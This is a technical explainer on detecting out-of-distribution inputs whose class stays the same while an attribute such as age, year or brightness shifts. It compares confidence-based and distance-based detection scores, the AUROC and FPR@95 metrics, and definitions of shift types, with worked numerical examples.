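# Detecting inputs that differ only in an attribute such as age: out-of-distribution detection under attribute shift

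## How unfamiliar inputs are detected and how detectors are scored

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its developers then test it on new examples from the same source, which researchers call in-distribution data. In use, it also receives other inputs, such as an object that is not on the list, an X-ray from a badly adjusted machine, or a product review written ten years after the training set. The classifier assigns these to one of its classes too, often with high probability. Out-of-distribution detection means trying to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave the problem its usual form in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits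 them with coining the name.

Most detectors since then target inputs from new classes. In attribute shift, the classes stay the same but one property of the inputs changes, such as the age of the people in a set of photographs. Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) first measured this systematically in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*. In one of their experiments, used here as a running example, they took 1,282 photographs of 26-year-olds as in-distribution data and trained a network to classify the faces as male or female. It classified 94.6% of test faces of that age correctly. If the network is then given a photograph of a four-year-old girl, "female" is still the right answer, but the training for this task included no children. Whether a detector can flag the photograph as out-of-distribution depends on what it computes from the network.

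### Class scores, features and the threshold

The network turns the pixels of a face $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ of features, the numbers in its last layer before the output. (In the face network there are 128 of them.) From the features it computes one class score per class, each a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$z_c = w_c^\top f(x) + b_c$$

The class with the highest score wins. The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

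$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a face gets a class score of 4 for female and 1 for male. Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, the probability of "female" is $54.6/57.3 \approx 0.95$. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two class scores are equal, so both probabilities are 0.5.

A detector also gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$. As Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) describe in *ImageNet-OOD*, it accepts the input as in-distribution if $s(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$ and flags it otherwise. The threshold is normally set using familiar data alone, for example by running held-out faces of 26-year-olds through the network and picking the $\tau$ that 95% of them pass. The remaining 5% are false alarms that the user accepts. This step doesn't require photographs of children, which matters because in practice nobody knows in advance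 what sort of unfamiliar input will turn up.

### Scores computed from the class scores

The simplest choice for $s(x)$ is the probability of the winning class. This is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

The face above has an MSP of 0.95. A second face with class scores of 2.0 and 1.5 has $e^{2.0} \approx 7.4$ and $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, so its MSP is about 0.62. If the threshold is 0.70, the detector accepts the first face and flags the second.

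A detector can use the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to rank inputs even though the MSP is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the classifier is right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a network that classifies handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%. The score still separated noise from real digits fairly well, because real digits tended to score even higher.

ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, makes two changes to MSP. It divides every class score by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

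$$S(x;T) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It also alters the image slightly before scoring it, moving every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the winning probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\right)$$

The ODIN score is $S(\tilde{x};T)$. Liang and colleagues observed that the perturbation can raise the scores of in-distribution images more than those of unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them.

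At $T = 1000$ the two faces above score 0.50075 and 0.500125, which are nearly equal but in the same order as before. With only two classes, the temperature never changes the order, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the two class scores, and dividing every difference by the same constant preserves their order. The temperature also doesn't change the direction in which ODIN moves the pixels, so in a male/female network any advantage of ODIN over MSP must come from the perturbation. With many classes the temperature does matter, because at a high $T$ the score depends roughly on how far the top class score exceeds the average of all the class scores, whereas ordinary softmax gives most weight to the classes that score closest to the top one.

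The original method chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ by trying values on 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar dataset, so it was tuned on samples of the data it was meant to detect. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the search for $\varepsilon$ so that it needs no unfamiliar data. Park and colleagues followed that version and fixed $T$ at 1000.

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, drops the conversion to probabilities:

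$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detector uses $-E(x)$ as its score and flags inputs with low scores. With $T = 1$, the first face has $-E = \log 57.3 \approx 4.05$ and the second about 2.47. A third face with class scores of 9 and 6 would have the same MSP as the first, 0.95, because the difference is again 3, but its negative energy would be about 9.05. Energy reflects the overall size of the class scores, which softmax discards. Liu and colleagues give a real example where this helps, in which a familiar image and an unfamiliar one have nearly equal softmax probabilities (1.0 and 0.99) but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

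MSP, ODIN and energy are all confidence-based scores. Each takes its value from the class scores and from nothing else, so two faces with the same class scores get the same MSP and the same energy however different their features are. (ODIN could still separate them, since its perturbation also depends on how the scores respond to the pixels.)

### Scores computed from distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went back a step, to the features. Their method fits a bell-shaped cloud, a multivariate Gaussian, to the training features of each class. Every cloud has its own centre $\mu_c$, the mean of that class, but all of them share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the features spread in each direction and how they vary together:

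$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f(x_i)-\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training examples of class $c$ and $N$ the number overall. The score of a new input is the negative of its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

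The inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes this different from ordinary distance. It divides each deviation by the spread that is normal in that direction. Suppose the face network had only two features, with the female centre at $(-3, 0)$ and the male centre at $(3, 0)$, a variance of 1 along the first feature, 0.25 along the second, and no correlation. Three faces then score as follows:

| Features of the face | Squared distance to female centre | Squared distance to male centre | Score |
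|---|---|---|---|
| $(-2, 0)$ | 1 | 25 | −1 |
| $(0, 0)$ | 9 | 9 | −9 |
| $(-3, 2)$ | 16 | 52 | −16 |

The last face is only 2 units from the female centre in Euclidean distance, while the middle face is 3 units from both centres. The Mahalanobis score still ranks the last face as the most unusual of the three, because training faces vary so little along the second feature that 2 units is four standard deviations. MSP would rank the middle face as the most unusual, because it lies exactly on the decision boundary and has the lowest possible MSP, 0.5. The last face differs from the average woman only in a feature that does not help to tell the two classes apart, so a classifier built from these centres would give both the same high probability.

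Lee and colleagues justify the assumption that each class's features form a Gaussian cloud by showing that, if the clouds shared a covariance, the class probabilities would take exactly the softmax form. This makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it. They also found that assigning each image to the nearest class centre was about as accurate as using the network's own softmax. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) discarded the class information and measured distance from the features as a whole, and the detector worked almost as well. The paper concludes that the score does not depend on the classifier's confidence, which is the main reason to treat distance-based scores as a separate family.

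*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) presents the Gram-matrix score, another member of that family. The score is computed by measuring how strongly pairs of channels in a network's layers are active together, then adding up how far those values fall outside the range seen in training for the predicted class.

### AUROC and the false-positive rate

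To compare detectors, researchers score a set of in-distribution inputs and a set of unfamiliar ones and look at how far the two sets of scores separate. The usual summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of one set that a detector accepts against the share of the other as the threshold moves, but the area has a simpler meaning. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar input ranks as more unusual than a random in-distribution one:

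$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{in}}) > s(x_{\text{out}})\big)$$

If three adult faces score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 and two children's faces score 0.90 and 0.62, there are six adult–child pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the adult scores higher, with ties counting as half. Here the adult scores higher in five of the six, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50% on average.

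A value below 50% means that the detector tends to rate unfamiliar inputs as more typical than familiar ones. At 30%, reversing the score would give 70%, so the score does carry information. But a user would have to know beforehand that this particular shift reverses the ranking, and reversing the score would make the detector fail on shifts that it ranks correctly. Values only just below 50% are weaker evidence of a reversed ranking. When Park and colleagues tested ODIN on 25-year-olds, it scored 46.8%, which for practical purposes is a failure to tell 25 from 26.

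AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. "Positive" here means in-distribution. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses at random gets 95%. Subtracting FPR@95 from 100% gives the share of unfamiliar inputs detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

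FPR@95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy in one test, FPR@95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC worsened slightly, from 91.9% to 91.0%. Papers also differ in which inputs they treat as positives. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats the unfamiliar inputs as positives. AUROC is the same under either convention if the sign of the score is also flipped, but FPR@95 is not. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so it cannot be compared with FPR@95 figures from papers that use the other convention.

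### The standard test and its limits

Almost all published scores come from one kind of test. Researchers train a classifier on one dataset and bring in another, with no classes in common, to play the unfamiliar data. The classic pairing is CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks, against SVHN, photographs of house numbers. Lee and colleagues report these results for it:

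| Score | AUROC (%) | SVHN images flagged when 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.88 | 32.47 |
| ODIN | 96.65 | 86.55 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 93.92 | 54.51 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers and input perturbation | 99.14 | 96.42 |

Much of the strong result in the last row comes from added components. One is a weighted sum over all layers of the network, with weights fitted on validation samples. Sastry and Oore object that fitting these weights requires examples of the unfamiliar data. Park and colleagues avoided such fitting and used only the final features in their main results, so the third row is the closest match to the detector in their face experiment.

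Images of house numbers differ from photographs of trucks in framing, colour and texture as well as in class. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, divides its test sets into "near" ones, which differ from the training data only in class, and "far" ones, which also differ visibly in style. Zhang and colleagues put SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, in the far group for CIFAR-10, so a high score on it doesn't show which difference the detector picked up.

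Yang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a change of class from that of a change of style. They collected 31,807 images of new classes that closely resemble the training images, and compared them with images of known classes in an altered style. At similar distances from the training data, newer detectors responded more strongly to the change of style than to the change of class. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the network's prediction unchanged but lowered the image's rank by almost 40% under two of these detectors. These results may not mean that a change of age is easy to detect, because the style changes in the datasets are drastic, with sketches in place of photographs, and a 15-year-old's face differs much less from a 26-year-old's.

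Results on the newest benchmark also suggest that appearance matters. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched the validation images of ImageNet-1k, a standard set of 1,000 classes, and found 655 that belong to none of them. Because these images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, a detector cannot rely on a difference in source. They tried 21 detectors on ordinary classifiers, along with others made for models that match images to text, and no combination got FPR@95 below 51%. Appearance may not fully explain this, since human annotators had also once mistaken these images for one of the 1,000 classes. Like most work in the field, the benchmark counts an image as unfamiliar only if its class is not on the list.

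Under that definition, the four-year-old girl is in-distribution because the network knows her class, "female". Similarly, Zhang and colleagues state that a blurry photograph of a dog still counts as in-distribution in their broader tests. *ClusterMine* (2025) describes an ideal detector as one that reacts to new classes and stays robust to changes that leave the label intact. By that standard, a detector would score lower for flagging the girl.

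Even if we want a detector to flag a face of an unfamiliar age, a good result on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is weak evidence that it will, because that face resembles the training data far more than a house number resembles a truck. Hendrycks and Gimpel found early evidence that inputs closer to the training data are harder to detect. They trained a network on newspaper text to label each word's part of speech, then used MSP to detect words from other sources. The AUROC was 80% for tweets and 61% for weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The gap is larger in the face experiment. The Mahalanobis score on final features reached 93.92% against house numbers, but only 51.2% when Park and colleagues used it to separate one-year-olds from 26-year-olds.

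## What counts as an attribute shift

### The definition

In the face experiment, the attribute $A$ is age, and its value $a$ in the training data is 26. When the attribute moves by an amount $\delta$, Park and colleagues write the new data as

$$\mathcal{D}_S^{A=a+\delta} = \{\mathcal{X}', \mathcal{Y}'\}$$

where $\mathcal{X}'$ contains the new inputs and $\mathcal{Y}'$ their labels. The labels come from the same set $\mathcal{K}$ as in training, here male and female. For the photograph of the four-year-old girl, $\delta$ is −22. The detector should report that the photograph does not come from the training distribution. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) adopts the opposite convention, as *OpenOOD v1.5* does.

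The definition sets no minimum for $\delta$, so a 25-year-old's face counts as shifted just as an infant's does, although few people could tell 25 from 26 in a photograph. An AUROC near 50% may therefore mean that the detector missed a change or that there was hardly any change.

Writing the new value as $a+\delta$ also assumes that the attribute has ordered values, as age, year and brightness do. The hospital that took an X-ray is an attribute too, but its values have no natural order, so adding $\delta$ to one is meaningless.

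Other properties may change along with the attribute. Whether a book review dates from 2005 or 2014 is not directly visible in its text, but Park and colleagues noticed that later reviews were shorter and used more adjectives. Photographs of babies may also differ from those of adults in pose or framing, and a detector that flags them could be responding to those differences. Label proportions may change too, since the definition requires only that the set of labels stay the same. If most of the children were girls, a detector that scored women lower than men would gain some AUROC from the imbalance. Park and colleagues guarded against this in their review data by using 1,500 positive and 1,500 negative reviews for each later year.

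The detector has to classify each input separately. Testing a batch is easier because the test can combine small differences across hundreds of inputs, even if no single input looks unusual.

### A nuisance attribute depends on the task

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, treat the label as one attribute among many. If an input $x$ has attributes $y^1, \dots, y^m$, then

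$$p(x, y^1, \dots, y^m) = p(y^1, \dots, y^m)\; p(x \mid y^1, \dots, y^m)$$

The first factor gives the frequency of each combination of attributes, and the second describes what inputs with that combination look like. Wiles and colleagues assume that a shift alters only the first factor. For example, leaving four-year-old girls out of a training set changes their share of the data but not what they look like.

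Whoever sets the task chooses one attribute as the label, and the others become nuisance attributes. In Wiles and colleagues' medical example, the label of a mammogram is cancer or benign, and the hospital is a nuisance attribute. If the task were to recognise the hospital, the hospital would be the label and the presence of cancer would be a nuisance attribute.

The face photographs come from UTKFace, a dataset that records each person's age, gender and ethnicity, so the same photographs can be used for several tasks. Suppose a second network learns to predict age, with one class for each year from 20 to 29. The four-year-old girl belongs to none of its classes, so her photograph, an attribute shift for the male/female network, is a semantic shift for this one. Gender is now the nuisance attribute, so if all the training photographs showed women, a photograph of a 26-year-old man would be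 an attribute shift. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) likewise builds many shifts from one dataset by pairing different classes and attributes in collections such as CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

Wiles and colleagues' nearest equivalent to attribute shift is "unseen data shift", in which some values of an attribute occur only after training. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) later reused the category. Unlike Park and colleagues, Wiles and colleagues require the training data to contain more than one value of the attribute. A network trained on red and blue squares can learn that colour does not predict shape, and may then handle green ones. The face network was trained on a single age, so it had no comparable chance to learn which features vary with age and which with gender.

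### Neighbouring kinds of shift

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute shift | One property of the inputs; the classes stay the same | The male/female network receives a four-year-old's face |
| Semantic shift | Inputs belong to new classes | The network receives a photograph of a truck |
| Covariate shift | The distribution of inputs; correct labels stay the same | Faces arrive from a new website, with other ages, poses and cameras |
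| Image corruption | Noise or damage in the image | Camera shake blurs a 26-year-old's face |
| Change of visual domain | The medium | The network receives a pencil sketch of a 26-year-old |
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of groups | Children rise from 1% of the faces to half |
| Concept shift | The correct label for the same input | The legal drinking age rises, and a 19-year-old's face moves from "may buy alcohol" to "may not" |

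Covariate shift is the broadest of the label-preserving kinds. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues define it by two conditions:

$$P_{\text{tr}}(x) \neq P_{\text{te}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{tr}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{te}}(y \mid x)$$

where "tr" stands for training and "te" for test. Attribute shift fits this definition, as do corruption and a change from photographs to sketches. The second condition needs some care here, because the training data contain no four-year-olds and so give no label probabilities for such faces. One has to read it as a statement about the correct label, which comes from outside the training set.

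Without that condition, the term would cover nearly everything, since new classes also change the distribution of inputs. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this looser notation in its table of shifts, where any change in the distribution of inputs is a covariate shift and any change in the distribution of labels is a semantic shift. A rise in the share of women alone would then be a semantic shift, whereas Yang and colleagues require classes that the training data lack. Lin and colleagues also list "demographic shift", a change in the distribution of sensitive attributes such as race and gender. They annotate age as a sensitive attribute too, so a change of age could count as a demographic shift.

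*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) uses "covariate shift" more narrowly, to mean noise or corruption in inputs from known classes. This definition excludes age, since a child's face is not a corrupted version of an adult's. Brightness is a borderline case. Park and colleagues changed it by editing existing X-rays, as one would to create a corruption, but they did so to imitate the different machine settings of real hospitals.

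A change of visual domain usually alters many properties at once. Lin and colleagues collected 100,000 faces in four domains (photo, art, cartoon and sketch). Colour, shading and texture all change between a photograph and a sketch, so no single $\delta$ measures the change.

The border with subpopulation shift is harder to draw. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe the training data as a mixture of groups, where $P_g$ is the distribution of inputs in group $g$. The data in use contain the same groups with different weights:

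$$P_{\text{src}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{tar}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

If children make up 1% of the training faces, a child's face is rare but still in-distribution. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate could flag every child and about 4% of the adults, and all of those flags would be errors. If $\alpha_g$ is zero for children, flagging them is correct. *Change is Hard* includes this case in subpopulation shift and calls it "attribute generalization". A network trained with one child among a thousand faces would probably score children much like a network trained with none, but under this definition flagging a child is an error for the first network and correct for the second.

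Concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, and when it does, a detector that uses only the inputs can't find it. It may also accompany an attribute shift. If a slang word in book reviews changes from an insult to praise over ten years, the correct label for the same sentence changes, so the change of year no longer preserves labels.

### Infants, and a cat among the dogs

A similar doubt about labels applies to the male/female network. UTKFace records a gender for every infant, so the label set stays the same, but the photograph may not reveal the gender. If an infant girl and an infant boy look alike, the best possible estimate for either photograph is about 0.5. This still fits the definition of covariate shift, because 0.5 was the right probability for such a face all along. But the shift brings in inputs that carry less information about their labels.

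Park and colleagues found that the features of younger faces move into the space between the male and female clusters, while the network's confidence falls. The cause could be unfamiliarity or real ambiguity in the pictures. Training a network on infants as well could distinguish the two. If its accuracy on infants stayed near chance, the photographs themselves would be ambiguous, and even a classifier familiar with infants would have low confidence.

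In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned to separate dogs from vehicles and then receives a cat. Whether the cat belongs to a new class depends on how the classes are named. It does if they are "dog" and "vehicle", but the boundary the network learned may separate animals from vehicles equally well, in which case the cat is an unfamiliar species within the familiar class "animal". Yang and colleagues call this a semantically-grounded covariate shift.

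Park and colleagues' definition gives a clear answer only once someone has named the classes. If $\mathcal{K}$ = {dog, vehicle}, a cat is a semantic shift. If $\mathcal{K}$ = {animal, vehicle} and the only training animals are dogs, a cat is an attribute shift in species. The training images and numeric class labels are the same in both cases, so training would produce the same network. A detector that computes its score from that network could not flag the cat under one naming and accept it under the other.

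To keep such cases out of their dataset, Yang and colleagues used WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts in which "dog" sits below "animal". They found the shared ancestor of each pair of training classes, then moved each class up to just below one of these ancestors, which made the classes as general as possible while keeping them separate. In a dog-versus-cat classifier, for example, the classes would widen only to canines and felines, so a horse would still be new. They then removed candidate images that fell within the widened classes. Under this method, whether a class counts as new depends on the other classes in the list. That doesn't seem right to me as a rule about either dogs or networks, but it does produce a cleaner test set.

 

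Some new classes are so similar in content to familiar ones that any cut-off looks arbitrary. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compares this to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of which grain of sand turns a pile into a heap. It replaces the yes-or-no division with levels of semantic and covariate shift. The scores of two detectors, GradNorm and RankFeat, barely changed with the semantic level, although both are meant to find new classes.

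### When a shift does not reach the class scores

The same research group tried to derive the line from the training classes. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, a paper first titled *Semantic or Covariate?*, begin with a linear classifier, which computes class scores directly from the input. They assume that each class $i$ forms a Gaussian cloud with centre $\mu_i$ and equal spread in every direction. The semantic difference space contains every direction that one can build from the differences between centres:

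$$\mathcal{S} = \operatorname{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2, \dots, \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

The covariate space $\mathcal{C}$ contains the directions orthogonal to $\mathcal{S}$. A shift is semantic in this sense to the extent that it moves inputs within $\mathcal{S}$. With $k$ classes, $\mathcal{S}$ has at most $k-1$ dimensions, so for two classes it is a line.

In the earlier Mahalanobis example, the class centres are $(-3, 0)$ for women and $(3, 0)$ for men, so $\mathcal{S}$ is the horizontal axis and $\mathcal{C}$ is the vertical axis. A group of new faces centred at $(-3, 2)$ differs from the women only in $\mathcal{C}$. Long and colleagues prove that training drives the classifier's weights along $\mathcal{C}$ to zero. All classes have the same average along $\mathcal{C}$, so the vertical position does not help predict the label, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks any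 weight that remains. The proof assumes balanced classes and a plausible but unproven condition on how the predictions vary with the inputs.

The new faces and the women therefore produce identical distributions of class scores. A detector that uses only those scores gets an AUROC of 50%, however far the new faces move along $\mathcal{C}$. Long and colleagues consider detection intractable in this case for post-hoc methods, which compute a score from the trained network without changing it. In a four-dimensional simulation, three detectors had AUROCs between 49.5% and 51.6% when the shift lay only in $\mathcal{C}$, and between 73.2% and 79.5% when it also had a component in $\mathcal{S}$.

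The theorem covers confidence-based scores. A distance measured directly on the inputs would still reflect the 2 units between $(-3, 2)$ and the female centre. Long and colleagues left feature-based detectors out of the simulation because the features there would have been the true coordinates. Whether distance-based scores also fail depends on how much information a deep network discards before its last layer.

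An experiment with dogs suggests that a classifier can discard much of the variation within a class. Long and colleagues trained one network on 100 dog breeds as separate classes. For a second network, they merged the same breeds into a single class, "dog", and added 99 other classes. They tested whether detectors could tell 26 unseen breeds from the familiar ones. For the merged network, an unseen breed is an attribute shift, and all 15 detectors, including those based on distance, scored between 50.0% and 53.0%. For the separate-breed network, it is a semantic shift, and scores ranged from 58.9% to 76.5%. The labels were not the only difference, since the merged network also trained on the 99 other classes, but its near-chance results were consistent across very different detectors.

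These results may not carry over to the face network, because the merged network saw 100 breeds under one label and could learn to disregard breed. Long and colleagues' theorem for non-linear models shows why this matters. It limits how strongly the output $f$ can respond to a covariate property $c$. If the training values of $c$ spread evenly over a range of width $w$, the limit simplifies to

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right| \le \frac{4\epsilon}{\kappa w}$$

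where $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on the training loss and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the loss function. Other things equal, ages spread over 50 years give a limit 50 times tighter than ages spread over one. With a single age, $w$ is zero and the theorem sets no limit at all. (In the linear case, weight decay still removes the response.) The theorem also assumes that the properties vary independently and that the response to $c$ is constant across the range. Faces violate the independence assumption, since beards, for example, depend on both age and sex. A change of age therefore moves a face partly within $\mathcal{S}$, where confidence-based scores can register it.

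Long and colleagues found the same mixture on DomainNet, a collection of images in six visual styles. They trained networks to recognise objects in five of the styles, then tested them on familiar objects in the sixth. KNN, in the last column, scores an input by its distance to the nearest training features.

| New style | Objects classified correctly (%) | MSP AUROC (%) | KNN AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
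| Quickdraw (simple doodles) | 14.5 | 80.4 | 88.0 |
| Infograph | 21.9 | 76.2 | 82.7 |
| Clipart | 61.7 | 53.0 | 73.7 |

MSP detected the new style well only where the classifier also failed on most of the objects, as expected if both effects come from movement within $\mathcal{S}$. On clipart, MSP was close to chance, but KNN still reached 73.7%, so the features evidently kept some style information that the class scores did not reflect.

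Long and colleagues also measured such leftover information directly, by training a linear classifier on a network's features to separate familiar from altered images. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images of known classes, the classifier reached an AUROC of 98.7%. They suggest that training on ImageNet may bring unintended factors into the semantic difference space. If so, the definition is weaker, because the space depends on what a particular network learned, and the list of classes is no longer enough to predict which attribute shifts a detector will miss.

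## Why a detector can miss an attribute shift

Which attribute shifts a detector will miss depends in large part on what the network learned, so the list of classes is not enough to predict them. Park and colleagues therefore looked at the features directly. They trained classifiers on faces, book reviews and hand X-rays, changed the age, year or brightness of the inputs step by step, and plotted how the features moved using principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the features onto the few directions in which they vary most.

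Younger faces drifted into the gap between the male and female clusters, although most still overlapped the clusters. Later reviews moved away from the training data and from the decision boundary. Brighter X-rays moved towards the boundary and also out to the edge of the training clusters. Park and colleagues sorted these movements by two properties, nearness to the boundary and nearness to the training data:

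| Where the shifted inputs land | Confidence-based scores | Distance-based scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary, between the training clusters | Work | Fail | Younger faces |
| Far from the boundary and from the training data | Fail | Work | Later reviews |
| Near the boundary, far from the training data | Work | Work | Brighter X-rays |

A two-dimensional plot of 128 features can hide a gap between two groups, so such plots alone are weak evidence. Park and colleagues also trained a small network on synthetic data with only two dimensions and three classes, then mapped each detector's score across the plane. The maps showed the same pattern.

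### A two-dimensional example

A case simple enough to calculate by hand shows where the pattern comes from. Suppose a network computes just two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each of its two classes forms a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in both directions and no correlation. The centres are $\mu_1 = (-2, 0)$ and $\mu_2 = (2, 0)$, and the classes are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of class 2:

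$$\log\frac{p(2 \mid x)}{p(1 \mid x)} = \frac{\|x-\mu_1\|^2 - \|x-\mu_2\|^2}{2} = \frac{(x_1+2)^2-(x_1-2)^2}{2} = 4x_1$$

The probability of class 2 is therefore $\sigma(4x_1) = 1/(1+e^{-4x_1})$. The second feature cancels out, so it has no effect on confidence, and the decision boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 0$. With an identity covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared Euclidean distance.

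If the user accepts 5% false alarms, the confidence detector flags points whose winning probability is below about 0.85, and the distance detector flags points whose squared distance to the nearest centre is above about 5.6. Three points cover the three rows of the table above:

| Point | Winning probability | Squared distance to nearest centre | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0.50 | 4 | Confidence only |
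| $(6, 0)$ | Above 0.9999 | 16 | Distance only |
| $(0, 5)$ | 0.50 | 29 | Both |

Real shifted inputs spread out instead of sitting on one point. If a group with the same spread as a class surrounds each of these points, the hit rates are:

| Centre of the group | Flagged by confidence | Flagged by distance |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 33% | 7% |
| $(6, 0)$ | 0% | 96% |
| $(0, 5)$ | 33% | Over 99% |

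A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still miss most of the inputs it should flag. For the group around $(0, 0)$, confidence has an AUROC of about 86%, but it misses two in three inputs at the chosen threshold.

Confidence can fail to detect a shift in two ways. If a group shifts parallel to the boundary, as in the case Long and colleagues analysed, the AUROC is 50%. If the group moves outwards to $(6, 0)$ instead, the classifier's confidence is higher than on its own training data, and the AUROC falls to 0.2%. When Park and colleagues tested confidence-based scores on the latest reviews, the AUROC fell well below 50%, which suggests outward movement.

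Park and colleagues found it interesting that energy performed almost exactly like MSP on all three datasets, and the example suggests why. Its class scores are $-2x_1-2$ and $2x_1-2$, so negative energy rises with distance from the boundary, just as MSP does, and both rank all inputs in the same order. Energy can add information when the overall size of the class scores varies separately from the gap between them, but when two class scores mirror each other, the gap determines the overall size. A real network's class scores need not be perfect mirror images, so this explanation is likely but not proven.

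*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes such failures to what each score measures. Confidence measures how sure a classifier is about the label, but a user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A classifier can also be unsure about ordinary inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects that each have a valid label, and confidence-based scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

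In one language test, Li and colleagues changed the genre of the text but kept the classes the same. They tested BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training sentences came from many genres, including fiction and transcripts of conversations, while the test pairs came entirely from image captions. With a threshold that 95% of familiar pairs pass, between 95.0% and 95.7% of the caption pairs also passed under each of four confidence-based scores, so the detector did no better than guessing. Perhaps training on many genres made the model insensitive to genre, much as Long and colleagues' merged network may have become insensitive to breed, but Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

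### Why distance misses inputs between the classes

The classifier in the example is least certain at the midpoint $(0, 0)$, but that point is not unusually far from the nearest centre, since about 12% of in-distribution points lie at least as far out. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is the standard training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the correct class but does not guarantee a wide gap between classes. When the gap is narrow, an input that leaves one cluster soon comes close to the other.

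The algebra supports them. If two centres are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the squared distance from either one to the midpoint is

$$\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{4}$$

$\Delta$ has to be almost 5 for the midpoint to pass a cut-off near 6. But at $\Delta = 4$, the gap in the example, the classifier is already right 97.7% of the time, so training gains little accuracy by moving the clusters further apart. Park and colleagues later added a term to the training loss to widen the gap.

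Distance has a second weakness, wherever the boundary lies. The Mahalanobis score adds up deviations over all features without singling out the ones the shift affects. Suppose a change of age moves one feature by 4 standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged. Distance measured on that feature alone would detect the change with an AUROC of 99.5%. In a network with 128 independent features, however, the squared distance of an ordinary input averages 128, with a standard deviation of 16. The shift adds only 16 on average, so the AUROC drops to about 75%.

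Li and colleagues measured this effect in four networks trained on ImageNet. They applied PCA to familiar and unfamiliar features together and kept the number of components that worked best for the Mahalanobis score. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. In the two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, irrelevant features accounted for nearly all of the error that using the features better could have removed.

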